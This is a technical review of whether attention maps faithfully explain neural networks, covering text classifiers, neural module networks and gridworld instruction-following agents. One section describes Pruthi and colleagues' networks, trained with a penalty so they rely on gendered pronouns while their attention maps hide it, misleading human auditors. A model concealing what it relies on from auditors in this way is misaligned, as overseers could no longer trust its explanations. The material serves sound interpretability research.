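The weights from the ordinary recurrent network were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four datasets; the exception was anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original's. So the learned weights aren't arbitrary. This is evidence that they mark words that help with the task, but the recurrent network may have relied on something else, so the result concerns the task ground truth more than the model ground truth.

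Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, so the existence of alternative weights is not an objection. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to require a unique explanation, and say that their own adversaries should concern anyone who wants one true account from an attention map. The two papers are therefore closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest.

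### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained whole networks, but with a more practical worry. They asked whether a developer could build a classifier that relies on forbidden words while its attention map shows almost no weight on them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − (total attention weight on the forbidden words))

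The penalty is near zero when the forbidden words get no weight and grows without limit as their share approaches one.

In one task the label depended entirely on gendered pronouns. Without the pronouns, a classifier reached at most 72.6% accuracy, so any network that does much better must be using them. A network that attends directly over word vectors, with no encoder, originally put 99.2% of its attention on the pronouns and reached 100% accuracy. After training with the penalty, it put only 0.8% of its attention on them, and its accuracy was still 99.2%. With a recurrent encoder, attention to the pronouns fell below a millionth of one percent and accuracy stayed at 100%.

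A recurrent encoder can use forbidden words despite their low attention weights by moving their information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues found that when networks can't do this, they tend to make the forbidden words' vectors larger, which compensates for the low weights and doesn't appear on a heat map.

The trick evidently works much better when the forbidden words are few and decisive than when they make up a large part of the input. In another task, each input was a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached, and the forbidden words were the whole review, almost half of the text. When the penalty reduced the encoderless network's attention on the review to 8.7%, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing.

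According to the paper, attention weights could still be informative in ordinary networks, which are not trained this way. But their value then depends on knowing how the network was trained, which an auditor may not know. In the paper's human study, people who saw the manipulated maps believed that a classifier with a strong gender bias did not use gender.

### Support, opposition and trust

Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't show whether a word supports the output or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the item with the highest weight and counted a violation if the network's confidence in its original answer rose. They averaged over three ways of removing items so that the result would depend less on any one of them.

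Raw attention weights failed the test in 31% of cases on restaurant and shop reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about photographs. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, lowered these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Almost every kind of explanation tested failed more often in networks with more layers.

The test counts only the sign of the change, so a region whose removal slightly raises confidence counts as much as one that nearly prevented the answer. It also assumes that people take a bright region to mean support. Someone who takes it to mean only that the network used the region would not be misled if that region opposed the answer. The results do rule out the common interpretation that the brightest region is the reason in favour of what the network did.

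Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied people's trust in networks rather than the networks. They divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them a network that identifies birds in photographs. Five groups also saw some kind of heat map, three saw other explanations, and one saw no explanation. The heat maps did not help people predict when the network would be right or wrong. Two of the other explanations did help. One showed how much a concept such as stripes mattered, and the other showed what change to the picture would have altered the network's answer. People rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

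The title claims more than the study can support. The network was a standard convolutional one with no attention layer, and all five kinds of heat map were saliency maps in the sense used here. The maps were assumed to be faithful, based on earlier work, and the study tested whether they helped people. The results give reason to doubt that heat maps help their viewers, but they are not evidence about whether attention weights are faithful.

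### The dispute since 2025

Opinions still differ on whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), which applies attention to a problem in physics, describes a consensus that attention maps provide an explanation of a model, if not the only one. "Consensus" seems too strong, since *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) treats the question as open and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, describes raw attention maps as unreliable causal explanations, but notes that they remain a common debugging tool.

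The networks have also changed. In the later layers of a transformer, each vector is a mixture of the whole input, so the problem that recurrent encoders caused is still there. One response is attention rollout, which combines the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula as a product over the layers ℓ = 1 to L:

Ã = ∏ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer ℓ, and the identity matrix I represents the direct connection that carries each vector past the layer unchanged. Rollout traces the weights back to the input, assuming that they show the proportions in which the vectors mix. The enlarged vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' networks violate that assumption.

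More recent work tends to draw hypotheses from attention maps and test them by intervention, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early experiments mostly concerned classifiers, and applies the test to language models that generate text. It confirms that an intervention has shifted 16% to 24% of the attention before testing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This check is worth copying because an unchanged output means little if the attention hardly moved.

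*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the recent result closest to instruction following, studied language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention on the forbidden word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These averages are too similar to predict whether the model would obey, but they cover many heads and could hide a few that behaved differently.

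### From words to grid cells

An agent such as the one in gSCAN has both kinds of map, but the objections don't apply equally to them. Its map over the command uses the outputs of a recurrent encoder, the design that did badly in the 2019 experiments. A high weight on "yellow" in "walk to the small yellow circle" may belong to a vector that mostly carries information about "small" or "circle".

The map over cells comes from a convolutional encoder whose widest filters reach three cells in every direction on a six-by-six grid. The vector for the small yellow circle's cell in the running example (row 4, column 4) can therefore draw on every cell of the grid, and even a corner cell's vector can draw on 16 of the 36. Convolution did better than recurrence in Serrano and Smith's tests, but their convolutional encoder combined five words at a time from texts that often had a hundred or more. The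 agent's vectors can draw on a much larger share of the input, which makes it closer to the recurrent classifiers than the word "convolutional" suggests. An agent that encoded each cell separately would be more like the feedforward encoder, for which attention matched the other measures fairly well.

A film review may express the same opinion ten times, but the agent's grid has only one small yellow circle. This makes the agent's task more like classifying the notes of diabetic patients, where a few words were decisive and changing the attention weights did change the output. Shuffling the agent's weights over cells should therefore change its output more than it did in most classifiers, at least when the encoder hasn't spread information about the target's position over many cells.

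How much altering the weights damages the output also depends on the step. In the running example, the agent starts at the left edge facing east, and the first correct action is to walk, whichever of the three objects is the target. Altered weights might well leave that action unchanged. The same test would be much more informative at the fourth action, where the agent should turn right if the target is the small circle but walk forward again if it is the large one.

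The objection about vector length applies unchanged to agents, because it held for a network with no encoder. Agents have no training penalty that rewards hiding, but ordinary training does not keep their cell vectors the same length. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would correct for this, but it would not show whether a cell supports or opposes the action. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such maps did about as badly as raw attention.

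Opposition is probably common in agents that handle relative words. If a researcher deletes the large yellow circle, the agent may become more confident of its path to the small one, since no other yellow circle could be confused with the target. A map that was brightest on the large circle would then count as a violation, even if the agent had worked out where to go by comparing the two circles.

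## Agents whose word modules communicate only through attention maps

A heat map shows attention weights but not the vectors they multiply. Kuo and colleagues removed such vectors from the messages between words in their gSCAN agent, so each word's network passes on only a map over the cells. Anything the word "yellow" contributes to the action must therefore be in its map. This is probably the best reason for trusting word maps that a design alone can provide.

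### From a parse tree to a chain of maps

A parser first turns the command into a tree. Each word in the tree has a module, a small recurrent network that the agent reuses in every command containing that word. The module receives the grid, after convolutional filters seven cells wide have encoded it, and keeps a memory of 20 numbers. It also receives the maps of its children, the words directly below it in the tree. In outline, the map of word w is

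A_w = F_w(G, m_w, A_c)

where F_w is the network for that word, G is the encoded grid, m_w is the module's memory and A_c stands for the maps of its children. A word at the bottom of the tree has no children, so its map can depend only on the grid and its own memory.

Suppose the command is "walk to the small yellow circle", and the parser puts "circle" at the bottom, "yellow" above it, "small" above that and "walk" at the top. The grid is the one from the running example, with a blue circle of size 1 added. If every module did what its word suggests, the maps would look like this:

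| Module | Yellow circle, size 2 | Yellow circle, size 4 | Blue circle, size 1 | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "circle" | bright | bright | bright | dark |
| "yellow" | bright | bright | dark | dark |
| "small" | bright | dark | dark | dark |

The order matters because the smallest circle on the grid is the blue one, so the "small" module has to compare sizes only among the objects that its child has marked. The "walk" module then receives a map with one bright cell and has to move the agent to that cell.

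The design also avoids the mixing of words that affected the text classifiers. The "circle" module never receives the words "small" and "yellow", so its map can't single out the small yellow circle just because the command asked for it. At the first step, the phrase "yellow circle" produces the same map whether the agent has to walk to the circle or push it.

### What happens when words can pass on more

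Kuo and colleagues compared three versions of the agent, which differ in what a word passes to its parent. Each score is the percentage of commands for which the whole action sequence was correct (exact match), averaged over three training runs. The version that passes only attention maps uses a semantic parser to build its trees.

| What a word passes to its parent | Ordinary test commands | Held-out yellow squares |
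|---|---|---|
| Map only | 96.73% | 94.91% |
| Map and state vector | 96.06% | 79.36% |
| State vector only | 49.83% | 4.37% |

A state vector is a list of numbers with no fixed connection to the cells. Adding one to the map made almost no difference on ordinary commands but lowered the average on the held-out combination by more than 15 points. The standard deviation across the three runs was 32.71. Given this mean and spread, and because no run can score above 100%, one run must have scored near 42% and the other two above 96%. The extra vector seems to have done little harm in two runs and a lot in the third. With only three runs, it's hard to say how often such a large drop would occur.

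The comparison also changes more than the form of the message. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that a map and a state vector cannot be matched in capacity, so agents given only the state vector could score poorly partly because of how much information it can hold. A map also has one number per cell, which is convenient for an agent that has to walk to a cell, whether or not it makes the agent easier to interpret.

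The agent in the first row could hardly get 96.73% of the sequences right without knowing which object the command meant, and its lower words can pass information to the top of the tree only through the maps. Together, the maps must therefore carry most of what the action needs from those words. The accuracy of the standard gSCAN network doesn't support a similar conclusion. Neither does the accuracy of the second version, because an agent with both channels might send the important information through the vector and leave the map unused.

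### Would a wrong referent be evident?

Kuo and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the maps will show a wrong referent. They support it with maps from example commands, not with a score over many maps. The claim holds only if the parent module uses the map and the map means what a viewer takes it to mean, and the design guarantees neither.

In some scenes, a parent module does not need its child's map. If the grid holds only one small object, the "small" module can find it without the map for "yellow circle". The top module can also store the target's position at the first step and use none of the later maps. A parent can also process a correct map incorrectly, sending the agent to the wrong object even though all the maps look right.

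*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports mistakes of this last kind in models that combine pictures and text. In these cases, a model's attention map marks the correct region of a picture, but the model's text gives the wrong attribute. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), by contrast, found that removing or corrupting a picture that a model had generated partway through a task affected the outcome more than removing or altering its intermediate text. These results suggest that each system has to be tested to see whether its later steps use its earlier ones.

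It is harder to establish what a map means, because the modules learn together how to use it. A map in gSCAN is 36 real numbers, nearly twice as many as a module keeps in its memory. The "circle" module could always highlight the top left corner, and the "square" module the top right. The "yellow" module also receives the grid, so it could use the highlighted corner as a code for the shape and locate that shape in the grid. The agent would still work, but a viewer would see a highlighted corner with nothing in it. A more ordinary code would mark the cell to the left of each circle, or every cell except the circles.

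The score on yellow squares is some evidence against the first of these codes. A "yellow" module that did the searching would have to learn what to look for when the corner meant "square", and training never included that pairing. The score is not evidence against marking the neighbouring cell, because that code would also work for new combinations.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a number labelled as one concept can also carry other information. They studied networks that first estimate a few concepts chosen by people and then predict the answer from those estimates alone. In one experiment the concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", the answer was whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the data contained no fours or fives. Both concept labels were therefore false for every digit, and a network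 using them should have been right half the time. A network that received the two estimated probabilities was right 69% of the time, because how closely a digit resembles a four or a five helps identify which digit it is.

The network that estimated the concepts in that experiment had not been trained on the odd-or-even task. Training the two parts together, as Kuo and colleagues train their modules, rewards the first part for passing on more information. In a second experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the network had places for only two. A network given the true labels of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (a measure of how well it separates the two answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A jointly trained network that used its own estimates reached 0.999, because the two estimates also carried information about the third concept.

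*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's estimate of it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By analogy, a map for "circle" would leak if it revealed more about the correct action than the positions of the circles do. If two numbers can hide a third concept, 36 numbers have room for a good deal more than a location.

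### Maps between modules in other networks

Kuo and colleagues' agent is a neural module network, a type of model that researchers had developed mainly to answer questions about pictures. Such a network turns a question into a small program and runs it with one trained module per operation. For example, to check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, it would find the dogs, filter them for black ones, count both groups and compare the counts.

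The model most similar to the gSCAN agent is TbD-net, which answers questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018, *Transparency by Design*). The modules that locate objects pass each other only attention masks, which contain a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the picture. Mascharka and colleagues argue that a network can learn to ignore attention unless it is forced to use it, so they multiply the picture's features by the mask before the next module processes them.

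They also scored the masks of the modules that pick out objects by a property, which Kuo and colleagues did not do. On 10,000 generated questions, they checked whether the centre of each attended region lay on an object the module was supposed to mark.

| Version | Accuracy of answers | Recall of masks | Precision of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| With a penalty on attention | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
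| With the penalty and finer picture features | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Recall is the share of correct objects that the masks marked, and precision is the share of marked regions that were correct. In the original network, more than half of the marked regions were wrong, yet it answered nearly every question correctly. Most of the misplaced attention was on empty background, which later modules could ignore because it contained no objects. The penalty more than doubled the precision and changed the accuracy by 0.2 points. Training the network to answer correctly had done very little to make its masks precise, and the same can happen in a gridworld, where most cells are empty.

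TbD-net also provides the best example of maps revealing a fault. Mascharka and colleagues trained it on scenes in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four, then swapped the colours. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The map for "cube" missed a cyan cube and put some of its attention on a brown cylinder, while the map for "brown" was correct. Over many scenes, the network's chance of identifying a shape fell from 0.90 to 0.22 after the swap, but its chance of identifying a colour fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. As the maps had suggested, the network had learned to rely on colour to identify shapes, but not on shape to identify colours. Kuo and colleagues expect their maps to expose this kind of error.

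But a module can also learn to encode its output in a form specific to the next module. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) describes a network that marks the objects a phrase refers to, in simulated scenes where the right answer is available for every step. Its modules pass on 128 numbers per position, and the researchers turned these into a visible mask by attaching the network's final module to each intermediate step. Nearly all the modules did the jobs they were named for. The exception was "Unique", which should carry over the object already found. Its mask often looked most like everything except that object, and the average overlap with the correct region dropped by 0.66 after it. The mask was normal again after the next module, so looking at the "Unique" step alone would wrongly suggest that the network had lost the object. The researchers suspect that the network uses "Unique" to prepare the input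 for the next operation.

Kuo and colleagues' claim also depends on people noticing the errors. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) tested whether people can do this. Evaluators looked at the attention maps and module choices for each step, without seeing the final answer, and judged whether the network had got it right. Half the cases were errors, so guessing would score 50%. The evaluators were right 54.5% of the time for the version that had learned from expert programs, with a margin of error of 6.9 points, and 62.5% of the time for the version that had not. Yet they rated the first version slightly clearer, at 3.47 out of 4 against 3.33. The researchers suspect that it learned to produce an intuitive sequence of steps that may not be how it solves the problem.

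### Scoring every module's output

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough check of module outputs, in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module produces what a person reading the program would expect. This is narrower than the sense of "faithful" used so far. A module's output is always a real step in the computation, and their score measures whether that step matches the module's name.

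One of their two tasks was NLVR2, where a network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Experts marked the correct regions for every module in 536 examples. The researchers gave the network the correct programs, so parsing mistakes could not affect the result. They scored each module's regions by F1. The best possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among regions that an object detector had proposed.

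| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module that also receives picture features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with modules pretrained on known regions | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with pretraining and words encoded in isolation | 68.7% | 0.47 |

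The most accurate version had the least faithful modules. In one example, its module for finding objects gave meaningless probabilities to most regions, but the counting module still gave the correct count of three. The counting module could do the finding and filtering itself because it had access to the picture's features. The value of 0.11 depends partly on the averaging method. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over single uses of a module instead of over examples, the same network scored 0.39 and the best one 0.55. The two versions ranked in the same order under every method they tried.

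Together, the remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and left the modules well short of 0.89. They also worked unevenly, with the improved network averaging 0.71 at finding dogs but only 0.05 at finding safety pins.

The second task, DROP, requires counting, sorting or arithmetic to answer questions about a passage of text. The researchers scored the modules on how much probability they put on the correct words, with lower scores being better. Supervising the outputs of some modules improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the F1 of the answers slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a version trained without correct programs, removing a module that could skip the reasoning and extract an answer directly improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, notes that in general simpler modules have less capacity to learn and supervised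 ones require extra annotation.

Kuo and colleagues' agent already has one of these remedies, because it processes each word in a separate module. Its "circle" module therefore can't make the mistake seen in Subramanian and colleagues' network, where the module for finding llamas could also use the word "eating" from the sentence and marked no llamas in a picture where none were eating. However, the top module in the gSCAN tree receives both its child's map and the scene, like the counting module that did worst. An agent whose top module received only the map and the agent's own position would be easier to trust, though it might perform worse. Supervising the maps would take little extra work, because the simulator records which cells hold circles.

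The agent's success on held-out yellow squares is not a reliable sign that its modules do their named jobs. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether more faithful networks generalize better and got mixed results. Supervising the modules on DROP raised performance on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3, but on NLVR2 the least faithful network tended to generalize best.

Later work improved module outputs without supervising them directly. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) addressed a failure on DROP. When a question asked for the longest field goal in a football report, a network's "find" module would select only that one, instead of selecting every field goal for a later module to compare. The paper paired such questions with others that share a step, such as "What were the field goals?", and penalized the network when "find" gave different results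 for the two. The faithfulness score improved from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better), and the F1 of the answers rose from 70.3 to 73.5. The faithfulness scores aren't comparable with Subramanian and colleagues' because they were measured on a different set of questions.

The gSCAN agent already has some of this consistency, because "yellow circle" produces the same first map under any verb. But a module can be consistent and still wrong, as a "circle" module would be if it lit the same corner in every command. The same study found this limit when it paired only questions about the longest event with questions about counts. The score hardly improved, from 110.4 to 99.2 on that subset, because "find" could satisfy the penalty by selecting the longest event in both the original question and its partner. When the study also included questions about the shortest event, the score improved to 25.9.

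## Scoring maps against the known target in a gridworld

Kuo and colleagues illustrated their claims with maps from example commands. In a gridworld, the simulator stores the target's cell, so a program can score every map an agent produces by comparing it with that cell. Scoring every map across thousands of scenes removes the risk of hand-picked examples. The score only measures how well the map matches the correct target, so a high score doesn't show that the agent relied on the map.

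### Soft F1 on a small grid

Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, used a score called soft F1 for maps that give each cell a number between 0 and 1. Let Sⱼ be the map's value at cell j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the cell holds the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P = Σ yⱼSⱼ / Σ Sⱼ

R = Σ yⱼSⱼ / Σ yⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The precision P is the share of the map's total brightness that lies on goal cells, and the recall R is the average brightness of the goal cells. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only if both are high. Scoring the map by its number of correct cells would work badly, because a completely dark map of an eight-by-eight grid with one goal is correct on 63 of the 64 cells.

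Suppose the instruction is "go to the red ball", and the room also contains a red box, a blue ball and a grey key. A map gives 0.9 to the red ball, 0.1 each to the red box and the blue ball, and 0 to every other cell. Its precision is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, its recall is 0.9, and its soft F1 is 0.86.

| Map | Red ball | Red box | Blue ball | Grey key | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.86 |
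| Everything red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only the goal, but dim | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Every object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Only the wrong object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dim map marks only the goal, yet it scores little better than the map that marks every object. An agent that headed for the brightest cell would always succeed with the dim map but would have to guess with the other map. Looking at precision and recall separately therefore helps when a score is in the middle of the range.

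Attention weights sum to one, so when there is a single goal cell, their soft F1 equals the weight on that cell. An even split over the four objects would then score 0.25 instead of 0.40.

### Maps that ignore the words

The map that marks every object scores 0.40, even though it would be the same for any instruction. With n objects, one of which is the goal, such a map scores 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 in a room with two objects and 1 in a room with one. A soft F1 of 0.6 would therefore be good evidence of a link between words and objects in a crowded room, but in a room with two objects it would be lower than the score of a map that ignores the instruction. Any score of this kind should be compared with a word-blind baseline, which is the score of a map computed from the scene alone. Photographs have a similar problem. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network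 Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that always choosing the centre of the picture does well in one common test, because the object is often there.

A stricter baseline ignores only the colour or only the object type. The map that marks every red object scores 0.67 in the example. If each of three distractors has one of BabyAI's six colours at random, the goal is the only red object in 58% of rooms, and the map is perfect in those rooms. Its average soft F1 over all rooms is about 0.85. A map that ignores the colour and marks every ball would average about 0.72, because BabyAI has only three types of object to find, so distractors match the goal's type more often than its colour.

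So a network could score 0.85 without learning what "ball" means. Researchers can prevent this by choosing distractors that share one attribute with the goal, much as the gSCAN generator does for "small" and "big".

### Familiar and held-out goals

Spilsbury and Ilin tested several ways of computing a map of the goal in BabyAI's GoToLocal task, where every instruction has the form "go to the red ball" or "go to a red ball". They let the agent see the whole eight-by-eight grid. The agent must walk to the right object and then signal that it is done. Signalling in front of the wrong object ends the episode without a reward, so the agent can't succeed by trying each object in turn.

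Six combinations of colour and type never appeared as goals in training: red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. Each of these words appeared in other training goals. The paper reports 18 training goals, but removing six from the 18 possible combinations leaves 12, or 24 instructions if versions with "a" and "the" are counted separately.

Their own network compares words with one attribute of a cell at a time:

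Sⱼ = ∏ₐ σ(α Σ_w (cⱼₐ · g_w) + β)

Here cⱼₐ is the vector for attribute a of cell j, such as its colour, and g_w is the vector for word w. Both have length one, so their dot product measures how similar they are. For each attribute, the network adds up the similarities to all the words and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the results for the different attributes. The learned numbers α and β are the same everywhere.

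For "go to the red ball", the word "red" should give cells with red objects a high colour score, and "ball" should give cells with balls a high type score. If a match scores 0.95 and a mismatch 0.05, multiplying the two scores gives about 0.90 for the red ball, about 0.05 for the red box and less than 0.01 for the grey key. These products form one map for the whole instruction, not one for each word. They aren't attention weights in the strict sense, because they don't have to sum to one.

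The network can make these comparisons only because each grid cell lists its colour and type separately, unlike a camera image. Spilsbury and Ilin add a sparsity penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the absolute similarities between every word and every attribute. The penalty pushes each association towards zero unless the network needs it. It applies to the whole vocabulary, so it also discourages links between words and attributes that rarely occur together.

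The demonstrations don't say which cell is the goal. Spilsbury and Ilin found that training the map and the rest of the agent together gave results that depended heavily on the random starting point, so they trained the map on a separate problem. The network has to judge whether a scene is the end of a successful episode for a given instruction. At that moment the agent faces the goal. A second network therefore produces a mask M, a set of weights over cells that should settle on the cell in front of the agent, and the judgement is

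D = Σ MⱼSⱼ

This sum is large only if the agent is facing a cell that the map marks as a goal. Training contrasts final scenes from episodes with the same instruction and episodes with different instructions, and sometimes uses a scene from the middle of an episode. To help the mask find the right cell, another term in the objective rewards it for selecting similar cells in two final scenes with the same instruction.

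They compared this network with four alternatives trained on the same problem. FiLM is a convolutional network that scales and shifts its features according to the sentence. "Sparse attention" keeps the penalty but treats all the attributes of a cell as one vector, while "factored attention" separates the attributes but has no penalty. Each score is the average of the middle half of results across random starts, amounts of training data and saved versions of the network.

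| Network | Soft F1, familiar goals | Soft F1, held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse attention | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored attention | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse factored attention | 0.951 | 0.951 |

FiLM's maps are almost perfect on familiar goals but fail on new ones. With one goal in the room, a map that shades all 64 cells at full strength would score 0.03, twice FiLM's score on new goals. A network that learns each combination as a unit may learn that red balls are never the goal, since no training instruction asks for one. The score on familiar goals doesn't reveal this failure, and it ranks three other networks above the only one whose maps were equally good on both sets.

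On held-out goals, the map scores of the transformer and of factored attention varied a great deal between training runs, depending on the random seed. A single trained transformer could therefore score much higher or lower than the average of 0.799.

The sparse factored network is small enough to inspect directly. Apart from α and β, it consists only of word vectors and attribute vectors, so a matrix of their similarities shows which attributes each word is associated with. Without the penalty, the correct associations are weaker and some wrong ones appear, such as "box" with yellow. With the penalty, almost every word matches only its own attribute, and the matrix varies little between trained networks. When the attributes share one vector, the matrix shows little weight between "blue" and a blue key, a combination missing from training, which helps explain the score of 0.069.

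This matrix is better evidence about the network than the soft F1 scores. It shows how the words produce the map, so one can predict the map for a new scene without inferring the rule from examples. It does not show what happens to the map afterwards.

### What the planner does with the map

In the full agent, the finished map goes to a planner. Spilsbury and Ilin freeze the network that produces the map before training the planner, so this training can't change the map. The planner uses the map as an estimate of where the reward is and spreads this value from cell to cell, with a learned factor that depends on what each cell contains. Another network combines the spread values, the original map, the scene and the agent's state to rate the possible actions.

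The planner receives no other information about the instruction, so an agent that regularly signals in front of the right object, in rooms with several candidates, must be relying on the map. The same argument supports Kuo and colleagues' maps, but it is stronger here because the map module was trained and frozen before the planner was trained. The two therefore could not develop a private code, as modules that learn together can.

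The planner could still learn to correct a consistent error, such as a map that was always one cell off. Because the planner also receives the scene as input, the argument doesn't show that the map affected every step.

The full agent's performance is consistent with its map scores. With 50 demonstrations per goal, it did about as well as the better comparison agent did with far more, and it did just as well on held-out goals. Both comparison agents, one based on FiLM and one on a transformer, did worse on held-out goals than on familiar ones, although the transformer did fairly well with a lot of data.

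However, these results are only weak evidence about ordinary attention maps. Training pushed the map to mark the goal, so a high score partly shows that the training worked. The FiLM and transformer rows in the table also describe networks built to output a goal map, not the attention weights inside the comparison agents. A transformer that predicts actions directly from the sentence and scene might find the goal just as well while its attention weights marked something else.

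### Matching entities to descriptions

The agent that Hanjie and colleagues built for MESSENGER, called EMMA, had no separate training for its attention weights. It learned them from the rewards for winning and losing. For each entity e on the grid, EMMA computes a weight for every description i in the manual:

γᵢ = exp(q_e · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q_e · kⱼ / √d)

The vector q_e belongs to the entity's symbol, kᵢ comes from the text of the description, and d is the dimension of these vectors. EMMA then takes a weighted average of a second set of vectors, which carry information such as "enemy" or "goal", and places it in the entity's grid cell. The network that chooses the actions receives this average instead of the symbol. If EMMA matched the aeroplane with the thief's description, it would treat the aeroplane as having the role the manual gives the thief.

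To check the matches, Hanjie and colleagues took one random description for each of the 12 entities and plotted the attention weights as a 12 by 12 matrix. An even split would put about 8% of the weight on each description. EMMA put most of each entity's weight on the correct description. The matrix covers only one sample of descriptions, so it doesn't show how often the match fails across the thousands that crowdworkers wrote.

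An agent could match words to entities correctly just by counting how often they appear together. If the word "jet" appears in the manual whenever the aeroplane is on the grid, and other entities come and go, the pairing is easy to work out without playing. Hanjie and colleagues therefore designed some games so that counting would fail. The mage, the sword and the orb always appear together in training, so the word "mage" occurs equally often with all three. The dog, the bird and the fish form another such group. EMMA matched all six correctly, so it must have used what happened when it touched them.

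They also trained an agent that pairs entities with descriptions by counting, and one that receives the true pairing from the simulator. The table shows the percentage of games won. Stage 1 has three stationary entities, stage 2 lets them move, and stage 3 adds duplicates that can be told apart only by their movements.

| Agent | Stage 1 training, counting works | Stage 1 training, counting fails | Stage 1 test | Stage 2 test | Stage 3 test |
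|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairing | 97 | 96 | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| EMMA | 88 | 87 | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Pairing by counting | 97 | 51 | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| No attention, descriptions averaged | 91 | 90 | 6.7 | 4.7 | not tested |

Winning training games is almost no evidence that an agent's pairing is correct. Where counting fails, the counting agent pairs at random, yet it won half of its training games. The agent without attention won 90% of them. There were only 44 training games, and counting fails in just four, so an agent could memorize who plays which role.

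The test games are much better evidence, because any entity that is the goal or carries the message in them never had that role in training. EMMA won 85% of these games in the first two stages, while the agent without attention won hardly any. In stage 2, EMMA still won 75% of games when the descriptions used synonyms it had never seen, while the counting agent won 8.5%.

The formula explains the 10% in stage 3. The vector q_e depends only on the entity's symbol, so a mage that chases the agent and a mage that flees from it get the same weights even though they need different descriptions. The later part of the network receives each entity's last three positions and could in principle tell the two mages apart, but it rarely did. The 12 by 12 matrix has one row for all mages, so it can look flawless while the agent fails. It only tests whether EMMA matches entities to their names, and stage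 3 also requires telling apart entities with the same name.

The agent with the true pairing won 80% of stage 3 games, so finding the right description seems to be the main obstacle. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) still uses MESSENGER. An agent in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) did better than EMMA and made some progress on the hardest stage.

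### Word maps learned from reward

In *Combined Text-Visual Attention Models for Robot Task Learning and Execution*, Rauso, Caccavale and Finzi (2024) trained an agent that, unlike these two, produces a separate map over the scene for each word, and they scored those maps. The agent learned to follow instructions such as "go to the grey ball" and "pick up a box" in an eight-by-eight BabyAI room with four random objects. It saw a seven-by-seven window and learned only from a reward at the end of each episode.

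A convolutional network encodes the window, and the agent computes a softmax over the 49 cells for every word. It then gives each word a weight that depends on how concentrated its map is:

w = softmax(−H(A₁), …, −H(Aₘ))

H(Aᵢ) is the entropy of the map for word i, which is zero if all the weight is on one cell and log 49, or about 3.9, if the weight is spread evenly over all 49 cells. With just two words, one with each kind of map, the concentrated map would get 98% of the weight. Words such as "the" can therefore have little influence if their maps stay diffuse, but a meaningless word could still have a sharp map.

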